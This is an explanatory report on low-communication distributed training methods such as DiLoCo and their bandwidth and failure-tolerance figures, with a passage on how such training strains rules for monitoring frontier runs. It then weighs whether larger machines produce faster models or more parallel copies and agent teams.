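The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for "Distributed Low-Communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) adapted it from federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data. Each round has five steps.

1. All M sites start with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for H steps, using a standard optimizer such as AdamW. Site m ends up with parameters θ_m.
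3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters.

Only the fourth step requires communication between sites. The simplest update would subtract Δ from θ_old, which gives the average of the sites' parameters. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds:

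v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here v is the accumulated change, μ is the share of it that carries over, and η sets the size of the update.

Suppose two sites train the model that predicts the price of a flat, starting with w = 2. After H steps, one site has w = 2.3 and the other has w = 2.1. Subtracting these from the starting value gives −0.3 and −0.1, which average −0.2. With η = 0.4 and μ = 0.9, the first update raises the shared w by 0.15. If the sites again raise w by an average of 0.2 in the next round, the second update raises it by 0.22, and the updates grow towards 0.8 if every later round has the same average. When rounds move w in opposite directions, the accumulated changes partly cancel.

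In the main experiment, eight workers, each representing a site, trained a model with 150 million parameters that had already been through 24,000 ordinary training steps. They trained it for 64,000 more steps, merging their changes every 500. The table compares the results by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The time column covers training steps but not communication.

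| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, gradients exchanged at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than exchanging gradients at every step, with a 500th of the communication. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer update but left the ordinary optimizer's settings unchanged, even for the run with the larger batch. The last row, which matters more for very large machines, shows that one worker taking all the steps in sequence produced the best model with the same amount of computation.

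Increasing the number of workers from eight to 64 lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, although the larger group did eight times as much computation. Training that synchronises workers at every step has a similar limit, called the critical batch size.

The interval between merges mattered less. Perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher when the workers merged every 1,000 steps than when they merged every 50. The final quality was also similar whether each worker trained on a different kind of text or on a random sample of everything.

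### The bandwidth for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters

Suppose two sites each have the 8,192-GPU machine from the worked example of training inside one site, and together they train its 1.6-trillion-parameter model. Each step takes 2.4 seconds, and a full set of changes fills 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per number. If the sites exchange gradients at every step while the chips keep computing, the link must carry, in each direction,

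3.2 TB ÷ 2.4 s = 1.33 TB per second, or 10.7 terabits per second

If they merge every 100 steps, they send the same 3.2 terabytes once every 240 seconds. The average data rate falls by a factor of 100, to 107 gigabits per second.

A link of that size would still be too slow for the original DiLoCo, in which the sites send everything at once and wait for the result. The transfer would take 240 seconds, as long as the training between merges, so the chips would be idle half the time. Keeping the wait to 12 seconds would require a link of 2.1 terabits per second.

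*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this peak by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers and merging them at different times. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, one fragment merges at steps 100, 200, 300 and the other at steps 150, 250, 350, and so on. Sites continue training while a fragment is being sent. When the merged version arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own newer version.

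Each site also cuts the numbers it sends from the usual 16 or 32 bits to four. One bit gives the sign and three give the size to the nearest power of two. Each site adds the received numbers at full precision, so rounding errors don't build up in the sum.

If the example model is split into 20 equal fragments, one is sent every five steps and has 12 seconds to arrive. At four bits per number, each fragment takes up 40 gigabytes.

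| Method | Data sent at once | Time to send it | Bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 3.2 TB | 2.4 s | 10.7 terabits/s |
| DiLoCo, merging every 100 steps | 3.2 TB | 12 s | 2.1 terabits/s |
| Fragments, 16 bits | 160 GB | 12 s | 107 gigabits/s |
| Fragments, 4 bits | 40 GB | 12 s | 27 gigabits/s |

The last figure is a 400th of the first.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters on two simulated sites and reported about the same quality as with exchanges at every step. They also calculated that, to keep chips computing 95 per cent of the time, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters would need 1 to 5 gigabits per second with their method and 100 to 300 with exchanges at every step. The requirement hardly rose with model size because larger models also took longer over each step. A developer who adds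 chips to shorten the steps would therefore need more bandwidth.

Sending the model in fragments may also keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried to continue training during the exchange without dividing the model. At 1.5 billion parameters, training broke down after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with more frequent merges.

### The price of adding sites

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how DiLoCo's results change as models grow and more sites take part. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes from their data that going from one site to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, M sites need

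1.5^(log₈ M)

times as much computation as one site to produce an equally good model. For 10,000 sites the factor is 6.

The same rule gives a factor of 1.8 for the 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. Merging rarely would waste almost half of a machine whose buildings and racks cost $240 billion, while the network for exchanging gradients at every step would cost $410 million. On these figures, the fibre is worth its cost wherever it can be laid. But the rule is a rough extrapolation, and Google's later experiments suggest that the penalty can be much smaller.

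### Learners that do not wait for each other

Both versions of DiLoCo still require every site to finish its steps on schedule. If one site stops, the others soon have to wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed this requirement by dividing the chips into independent "learners", each with its own copy of the model. The learners can be thousands of kilometres apart or in the same building.

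A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared parameters and runs on ordinary processors. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and each merged every 24 steps, so one fragment merged at every step. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. The team usually set the quorum at one. If there is time to spare before the fragment has to be back, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can join. It then averages the versions it has received, giving each learner the weight

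weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

where both numbers count what the learner has done since it last received that fragment. A learner that took half as many steps with the usual batch gets half the weight. One that took the usual number of steps with half the batch gets a quarter, because its steps relied on less data.

A test with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips shows why the extra waiting time matters. The slowest learners were about 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the team also varied the learners' speeds at random.

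| Rule for merging | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge after one reports, with extra waiting time | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the extra time, the syncer often merged the work of only one learner, and the model became much worse. Adding the time left no chips idle, and quality was about the same as when the syncer waited for every learner.

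The team also had to change how the syncer averages, because they found that the learners' changes are almost at right angles to each other. The average of M such changes, each of length R, has a length of only about R ÷ √M, so 16 learners together would move the model a quarter as far as each moved its own copy. The team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately, except in the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. With 16 learners, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

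### Is the merged model as good?

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team compared eight learners with ordinary training, in which all chips exchange gradients at every step.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, eight learners | Images, ordinary | Images, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
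| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The differences are small, and neither method is consistently ahead. The team writes that its method does better relative to ordinary training as scale increases. Results from the 2-billion-parameter model support this, since training with eight learners was behind ordinary training after 26 billion tokens and ahead after 1.3 trillion. The evidence from larger models is weaker. In the shorter training runs, the image score is lower with eight learners at all three sizes, and the gap does not shrink steadily.

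Benchmark scores may also be too noisy to reveal a loss equivalent to a few per cent of the computation, because two models can differ widely in opposite directions on different tests. The team gave two versions of a 5-billion-parameter model the same further training. The version from eight learners then scored 35.4 on a mathematics test, against 23.8 for the ordinary version, but 18.6 on a knowledge test, against 21.4.

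Other researchers have had less success. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that their version of DiLoCo, built on a small open-source training program, produced worse models than ordinary training. Later stages of training did not close the gap, and the Google team thinks this shows how important it is to get the first stage right.

### Failures on machines that nobody has built

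Google separated the learners mainly because of hardware failure rather than distance. If each chip fails once a year on average, a machine with 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. Each failure interrupts the whole machine if all the chips work in step, but only an eighth of it if they are divided into eight learners.

The team simulated such machines and calculated the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training.

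| Learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, unable to continue with fewer chips | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One, able to continue with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Two | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Eight | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen | 99% | 93% | 86% |

A machine with eight learners does about as well as a single learner with an eighth of the chips. At 2.4 million chips, using eight learners instead of one raises useful work from 40 to 80 per cent.

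These chips existed only in the simulation. The team chose the failure rate and the machine sizes arbitrarily, and assumed that rearranging the machine after a failure takes tens of seconds. The physical experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. To test how failures affect the model, the team simulated a timetable of failures and, whenever a simulated chip failed, left out a matching share of the training batch. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way, with failures at the rate simulated for a 1.2-million-chip machine, scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images. An ordinary model trained without failures scored 70.1 and 58.7. The experiment therefore directly supports the claim about quality, but the percentages of useful work depend on the simulation's assumptions.

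Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), makes the advantage look larger by comparing 88 per cent useful work with 27 per cent for ordinary training. The 27 per cent figure is for a machine that can't continue with fewer chips. Google's own recent training runs can, so 58 per cent is the fairer comparison.

### Runs over long distances

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread over four regions of the United States, with three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange finished within the time of a single step.

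Douillard adds that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. That figure compares it with ordinary training over the same low-bandwidth links, a comparison the Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth. Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia exchanged gradients at every step and still ran at 96 per cent of single-site speed. Google's run shows that a company can use spare chips in distant places without first building a network for them.

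The same approach could work between continents. Suppose two sites 14,500 kilometres apart train a model with 32 billion parameters over a link of 25 gigabits per second. A signal takes about 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre. Sending all the parameters once at 16 bits each takes 20 seconds, nearly 300 times as long, so bandwidth is a much tighter limit than distance. At four bits per parameter, sending them takes 5 seconds, which could easily overlap with training if the sites merged their copies every few minutes.

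### How good the link has to be

Network operators design long fibre links to deliver data without errors 99.999 per cent of the time. Training may tolerate more errors, because it already averages many noisy gradients. In *A Link Budget for Learning* (November 2026), Reddy simulated four sites that merge their changes through a central hub over 1,000 kilometres of fibre.

Most of the tests used a tiny network with 22,000 parameters. Compared with a perfect link, sending 5 bits per number raised the final error by 0.4 per cent, 4 bits by 1.8 per cent and 3 bits by 5.2 per cent. The sites could also miss 2 per cent of the merges with little harm to the result. Using 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the capacity of one wavelength of light, to 158 billion numbers per second. Tolerating more downtime added only 6 per cent. At that rate, a single wavelength could carry all the changes to the 1.6-trillion-parameter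 model in 10 seconds, and a fibre carries many wavelengths.

Some bits have to arrive intact. In Reddy's format, 32 numbers share a scale that sets how large they are, so an error in the scale corrupts them all. When one in a thousand scale bits was wrong and the errors were scattered, all eight test runs failed.

Small rounding errors can also build up. With 4-bit numbers, the penalty grew from 1.8 per cent after 40 merges to 86 per cent after 640, because the hub's copy of the model and the sites' copies diverged. The penalty disappeared when the hub applied each update in the same rounded form that the sites received.

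Reddy also trained a language model with 70 million parameters, once and only through the early part of training, and it tolerated a single bit per number. Google's experiments suggest that this doesn't hold for longer training. By a standard measure of prediction error, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens was 0.09 per cent worse with 4 bits than with 16, but 32 per cent worse with 2 bits and 83 per cent worse with one. Reddy acknowledges that nobody has measured how accurate the updates must be late in a language model's training.

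### Training over the public internet

Some companies want to train models on computers that belong to many people and have only ordinary internet connections. A typical home connection can send about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over such connections if the participants exchanged gradients at every step.

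Rare synchronisation makes it possible to train smaller models across continents. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, using DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers and a merge every 100 steps. The participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging their changes, so communication took 16 per cent of the time. The model performed about as well as one trained conventionally with a similar amount of computation.

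Every participant in DiLoCo needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, which rules out most home computers once models become large. Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each participant only some of the model's layers, and compresses the activations they send each other up to 100-fold. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

The table compares internet training with Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's data. The third and fifth rows are hypothetical.

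| Training run | Computation, FLOP |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² |
| Largest internet runs by the end of 2025 | up to 6 × 10²³ |
| 100 days on a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, set the record for donated computing at its peak. Covenant AI has since trained a larger model than those in the first two rows. The model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters, and participants in its training send only the most important changes. At the end of 2025 the company's network, Templar, had a useful throughput of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is about 900 brain-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, but only a 300th of Epoch AI's estimate for a leading data centre at the time.

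Training runs over the internet have grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, and frontier runs by about 5. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the networks can find enough hardware. It estimates from Folding@home and Bitcoin that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than in 2025, and that growth at the present pace might last another three to six years. But at a factor of 20 a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years, so on these numbers internet training would run out of computers well before it caught up.

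Reinforcement learning is better suited to training over the internet. The model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score best. Participants can generate these attempts separately, using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. More than 800 computers contributed attempts to Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, and together they supplied four times as much computation as the machines that updated the model.

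### What nobody has shown at frontier scale

Google's largest published comparison of quality used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4 used about 17,000 times as much compute. The internet runs are larger than Google's comparison, but none of their developers also trained a matching model in the ordinary way on the same data, so we can't tell from these runs how much rare synchronisation reduces quality.

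It is also unclear how the method would work with very large sites. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, 23 sites share a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. If they synchronised rarely, each would take its own steps, using about 48 million tokens per step. For a good result, averaging the 23 sites' updates after many separate steps would have to improve the model as much as taking the same number of steps with the full batch. The experiments with eight and 16 learners are encouraging, but the models were small, and 16 learners did slightly worse than eight.

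Mixture-of-experts models, which most of the largest developers use, add a further difficulty because training has to spread tokens evenly among the experts, but each learner can balance only its own tokens. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found no serious loss in models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token, but the 1.6-trillion-parameter model in the worked example uses 49 billion.

A company with a fast network has little reason to take these risks now. Douillard calls near-perfect synchronisation "highly effective for today's state-of-the-art models" and presents the new method as preparation for larger machines. Developers may adopt it to cope with failures before they need it to cover long distances, since it would help on a campus with a million chips even if they were all side by side.

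### Rules that count on a few visible sites

Many proposals for monitoring AI assume that governments can find and inspect the sites where frontier models are trained, because these are a few large data centres or several linked by a dedicated fibre network. Rare synchronisation weakens this assumption in two ways. First, a company could divide a run among medium-sized sites with ordinary connections, and a rule that applied only to very large sites, or to sites with unusually fast links, could miss it. The sites would still need a great deal of power and many chips, and a government could still question the company that owned them. Second, models can be trained over the public internet, which is harder to supervise because the computers have many owners, possibly in many countries. Epoch AI concludes that internet training projects limit how small a model such rules can reach, but expects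 the projects to remain behind the frontier for the rest of the decade. A rule aimed only at the largest models could therefore keep working for some years, but a rule covering every model above a fixed amount of computation would become harder to enforce as internet runs grew past that amount.

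## Whether a larger machine makes a better thinker or more thinkers

Training a frontier model can occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months, but the finished model runs on a small fraction of them. The owner can use the rest to run more copies of the model, or try to make all the chips work on one train of thought.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system in many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent. Adding members can directly strengthen a collective, at least on problems that can be split into parts. Whether more chips improve speed or quality depends on how a model uses them.

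### How a model writes one token

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, data passes through every layer in order, and the token becomes part of the input for the next one.

Chips that share a layer have to combine their partial results in an all-reduce. With two all-reduces per layer, a model with 100 layers needs 200 for every token. Suppose half of the chips are at one site and half at another. A standard all-reduce crosses the gap twice, once to add up the parts and once to pass on the sums, so

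travel time per token = 100 × 2 × 2 × distance ÷ 200,000 km/s

Over 1,000 kilometres of fibre, 400 trips at 5 milliseconds each take two seconds. If each site sent the other its complete partial results, one crossing would replace every two, halving the time.

Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, is close to this example. It has 93 layers and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, ran it on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and measured 118 tokens per second for a single user, or about 8.5 milliseconds per token (*Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). The table adds the travel time to those 8.5 milliseconds.

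| Distance between the halves | Travel per token, every layer shared | Tokens per second | Travel per token, pipeline | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.02 ms | 118 | 0.0001 ms | 118 |
| 1 km | 2 ms | 95 | 0.01 ms | 118 |
| 1,000 km | 2,000 ms | 0.5 | 10 ms | 54 |

In the pipeline, each site holds half of the layers. Data crosses the gap once between the halves, and the finished token crosses back so that the next one can start. The table assumes each site has enough chips to process its layers as fast as before.

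Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts the speed of human thought at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 8 tokens per second. On that measure, the model is 14 times as fast as a person when it is in one place, and 17 times slower when every layer is shared over 1,000 kilometres. It is about as fast as a person when the halves are 55 kilometres apart.

Engineers can get more than one token from each pass through the layers by using speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This raised Kimi K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. On coding tasks, each pass produced about 4.7 tokens. At that rate, the version with layers shared over 1,000 kilometres would produce about 2.4 tokens per second, less than a third of human speed.

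Exchanges take time even when the chips are close together. In the tests in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026), they took up 30 to 40 per cent of the time spent writing tokens. In the Nvidia study *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues calculated that the chips waste much of their fast memory unless each exchange takes only about a microsecond. Light in fibre can travel 100 metres and back in that time, so chips that share layers at full speed have to be in the same building, even if their electronics add no delay.

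Bandwidth sets a tighter limit for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs hundreds of exchanges per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. As in training, engineers therefore keep the experts of each copy of the model in a single rack, where the links are fastest.

A pipeline can span much greater distances and, as Davies and colleagues note, raises the total output for all users. It doesn't make a single answer arrive sooner, because each token still has to pass through all the layers in order. It also lets machines that are too small to run a large model alone run it together. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) studies PETALS, a system that runs one model on scattered servers, each with only a few gigabytes of GPU memory.

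Another option is to process prompts in one data centre and generate answers in another. The first site has to send the second its KV cache, the stored results of processing the prompt. In *PDD* (2026), the transfer takes seconds over a long-distance link but happens only once per request. Meanwhile, a few chips at the first site start generating the answer, which cuts the wait for the first token by about 46 per cent compared with earlier methods of this kind.

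### More chips can slow one copy down

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, asked how fast a model can run if cost doesn't matter. With N chips sharing every layer,

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + model size ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

The second term is the time the chips need to read the parameters from memory, and it shrinks as N grows. The first term is the time for exchanges, which grows with N because more chips take part in each one. GPT-3 has 96 layers and fills 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. With four exchanges per layer on H100s, the formula gives these results:

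| H100s per copy | Reading parameters | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 ms | 1.7 ms | 83 |
| 42 | 2.5 ms | 4.2 ms | about 150 |
| 168 | 0.6 ms | 9.2 ms | 102 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 ms | 23.5 ms | 42 |

The last row exaggerates the slowdown, since engineers would connect that many chips in a branching tree instead of a ring. But the best number of chips is clearly far smaller than the number in a data centre. Erdil's estimates range from 11 chips for a model with 8 billion parameters to 173 for GPT-4, with the latter estimate based on a leaked description of the model's design.

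Newer hardware exchanges data faster, which raises the number of chips that works best. Davies and colleagues assumed that an exchange among more than 16 chips takes 1.5 microseconds. They calculated that Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters would generate 86 tokens per second on 8 chips and 776 on 128, which is nine times the speed with 16 times the chips. They stopped at 128 because they expected exchanges among more chips to take too long. To reach 10,000 tokens per second, developers would need smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms.

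Two racks are enough to generate 776 tokens per second, about 90 times the speed of human thought. The several thousand other racks on a campus can't increase that speed.

### Copies per site

Moonshot's model Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. With chips of the GB200 generation, it needs at least 16. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends installations of 64 or more chips, which can serve many users efficiently.

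Developers run DeepSeek-V4-Pro on similar numbers of chips. In the tests in *ISER-MoE* (2026), each group of eight chips that processed prompts held one copy of the model, and another copy, spread over 16 or 32 chips, generated the answers. The setup used 40 to 56 chips in one rack and handled 388 to 2,626 requests at a time.

If Abilene had its full 400,000 GB200s, it could hold 25,000 copies of Kimi K3 at 16 chips each, or about 5,600 with one copy per rack. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) notes that copies can handle separate requests without synchronising, so the distance between them doesn't matter.

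Each copy can also hold many conversations at once. Epoch AI calculates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that about 870 users can share a rack running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, before adding more stops raising the rack's total output. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 chip supported 57.5 coding agents at a time in a benchmark running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a target speed of 30 tokens per second. At that rate, a site with 400,000 such chips could run 23 million agents. In NVIDIA's own tests, described in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, the newer Rubin racks produced up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300.

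An operator has to choose between more trains of thought and faster ones. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300s, each user received 13 tokens per second in the setting with the highest total output and 73 in the fastest setting. Each chip processed about 11,000 tokens per second, including those it read, in the slower setting but only 139 in the faster one. Making each answer 5.6 times faster cut the total each chip processed by a factor of about 80.

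Some forecasts expect AI systems to be both numerous and fast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, expected a leading company at the end of 2027 to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of the company's computing power. It assumed large gains in efficiency and mostly specialised chips. Both assumptions matter a great deal because output on today's hardware falls steeply as speed rises.

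### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many copies on one problem is to let each attempt it separately and then choose an answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single attempt has a one in five million chance of finding a solution, 23 million attempts have a 99 per cent chance of finding it. This is a real gain from size, and the copies don't need to communicate. But someone or something has to recognise the right answer among millions of wrong ones. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, and a good set of tests can often do it for software.

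Without a checker, the usual way to choose among a model's answers is to take a vote, which stops helping quite soon. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A vote among 100 attempts is right about 10 per cent of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never, although nearly every group of ten attempts contains the right answer. Bay and Yearick found that votes settle within a few dozen attempts.

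Even with a perfect checker, each additional attempt at a set of problems tends to solve fewer new ones, because the model solves the easy ones first. Bay and Yearick show that, under a common assumption about how difficulty varies, the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts at each falls in proportion to n^(−α), where α depends on how many very hard problems the set contains. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share. Running more copies doesn't help with problems that the model has no chance of solving.

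Experiments with agents show the same gap between finding an answer and choosing it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gave two models up to 16 attempts at coding tasks and tasks requiring software tools. The share of tasks with at least one correct attempt kept rising, but the results from voting began to level off at 8 to 16 attempts. Comparing answers in pairs did worse than voting overall, though it improved faster as attempts were added. Using a stronger model, GPT-5, as the judge did not close the gap.

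A single agent can instead work for longer, but this also has limits. For a small coding model with 8 billion parameters, *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports little benefit beyond about 140 turns, because agents still working by then were usually stuck and repeating failed approaches. It recommends switching at that point to parallel attempts with a checker.

### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide a problem and discuss it, as people do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites a result in which five agents that correct errors by voting scored 89 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It describes as open the question of when a team does better than one strong agent on longer tasks with many dependent steps.

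*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents running on the same model. As agents were added, results first improved as they corrected each other's mistakes, then worsened as repeated information and conflicting arguments built up. The number of tokens grew as the square of the number of agents, which is expected if every agent reads what all the others write. On logical reasoning, adding agents made results worse from the start. Going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B by 27 per cent. The best team size may well be larger for current models than for this one from 2024.

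*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software teams. Its title refers to Frederick Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. When there were few agents, adding one reduced the tokens each agent needed. Beyond an efficient range, each added agent saved less, while total token use kept rising. The efficient range depended on how the agents' work was organised.

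One reason for these limits is that agents built on one model tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes its name from the French engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. In a team of agents, the corresponding loss is that each new member adds less independent evidence. A formula from survey statistics shows how severe this can be. If any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then

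independent answers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

When the correlation between answers is ρ = 0.1, ten answers are worth about five independent ones, a thousand are worth 9.9, and no number of answers is worth more than ten. Bay and Yearick use the formula to show how well repeated attempts measure a model's accuracy. This limit does not apply to a search with a reliable checker, because one correct answer is enough.

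Some teams of agents are also unnecessary. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of specialised instructions, or skills, can come close to a team's results with far fewer tokens and less delay. The agent's performance fell once the library grew past a certain size, especially if many of the skills were similar.

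### Should a data centre be compared with a company?

If a campus runs millions of agents that exchange messages, comparing it with one brain seems unfair, because humans also work in large groups. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and companies and scientific communities span continents even though each brain has to fit in a skull.

Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's computers could have replaced in late 2025 on tasks that AI could already do. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours gets through 240,000 tokens, so that output would equal 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a working day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and arrived at 7 million workers,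 with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. The whole human workforce is several hundred times larger than the 7 million estimate. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the same hardware would match only about 100,000 brains.

The objection is right that size alone doesn't separate a collective of copies from a human organisation, but the collective has several advantages that no company has. Training one model trains all its copies, whereas every new employee has to learn the job separately. Epoch AI adds that if copies could learn from their work and share the results, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

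Copies also read much faster than people. A person would need 16 minutes to read a report of 8,000 tokens at the speed of thought that Epoch AI assumes. By Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, reading it takes up about a millisecond of a GB200 rack's computing time, or somewhat more at realistic efficiency. The resulting KV cache fills about 280 megabytes. Unlike a person, a copy could send this cache to another copy, which would take about a tenth of a second over a link of 25 gigabits per second, and the second copy could continue without reading the report.

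Distance hardly affects a collective of this kind. At 118 tokens per second, a copy takes 68 seconds to write an 8,000-token report, and sending the text over 1,000 kilometres adds 5 milliseconds. The agents could work almost as well in ten different cities as in one building. The collective benefits from having more chips in total, though a large site may be cheaper or easier to manage.

Human organisations do have one advantage, which is that people with different training and experience are less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of the same model. A company can reduce this problem by using several different models, but it then has to train each one, and sharing between them is harder. Agents also need managing, and the studies of agent teams found the same growing coordination overhead that limits human teams.

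Bostrom thought the line between a collective and a single mind might not be permanent. In a passage reproduced by organism.earth, he asks whether the internet could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". With present methods, the parts of such an intellect could exchange text across the world, but sharing every layer of a model would make them extremely slow.

### What a single thinker gains

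A larger machine can still produce a better single thinker by training it. The training improves the model's parameters, so the model keeps the benefit even when it answers questions without using most of the machine.

Kimi's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, suggest how using a larger model compares with using more agents. Kimi K2.6 scored 83.2 per cent as a single agent and 86.3 per cent as a "swarm" that can use hundreds of agents, All Things How reports. The larger Kimi K3 scored 91.2 per cent as a single agent, according to Moonshot AI. The swarm removed less than a fifth of the single K2.6 agent's failures, while K3 had about half as many failures as that agent. K3 is also newer, so its better score doesn't measure the effect of size alone. Web searching divides easily among agents, which should favour the swarm.

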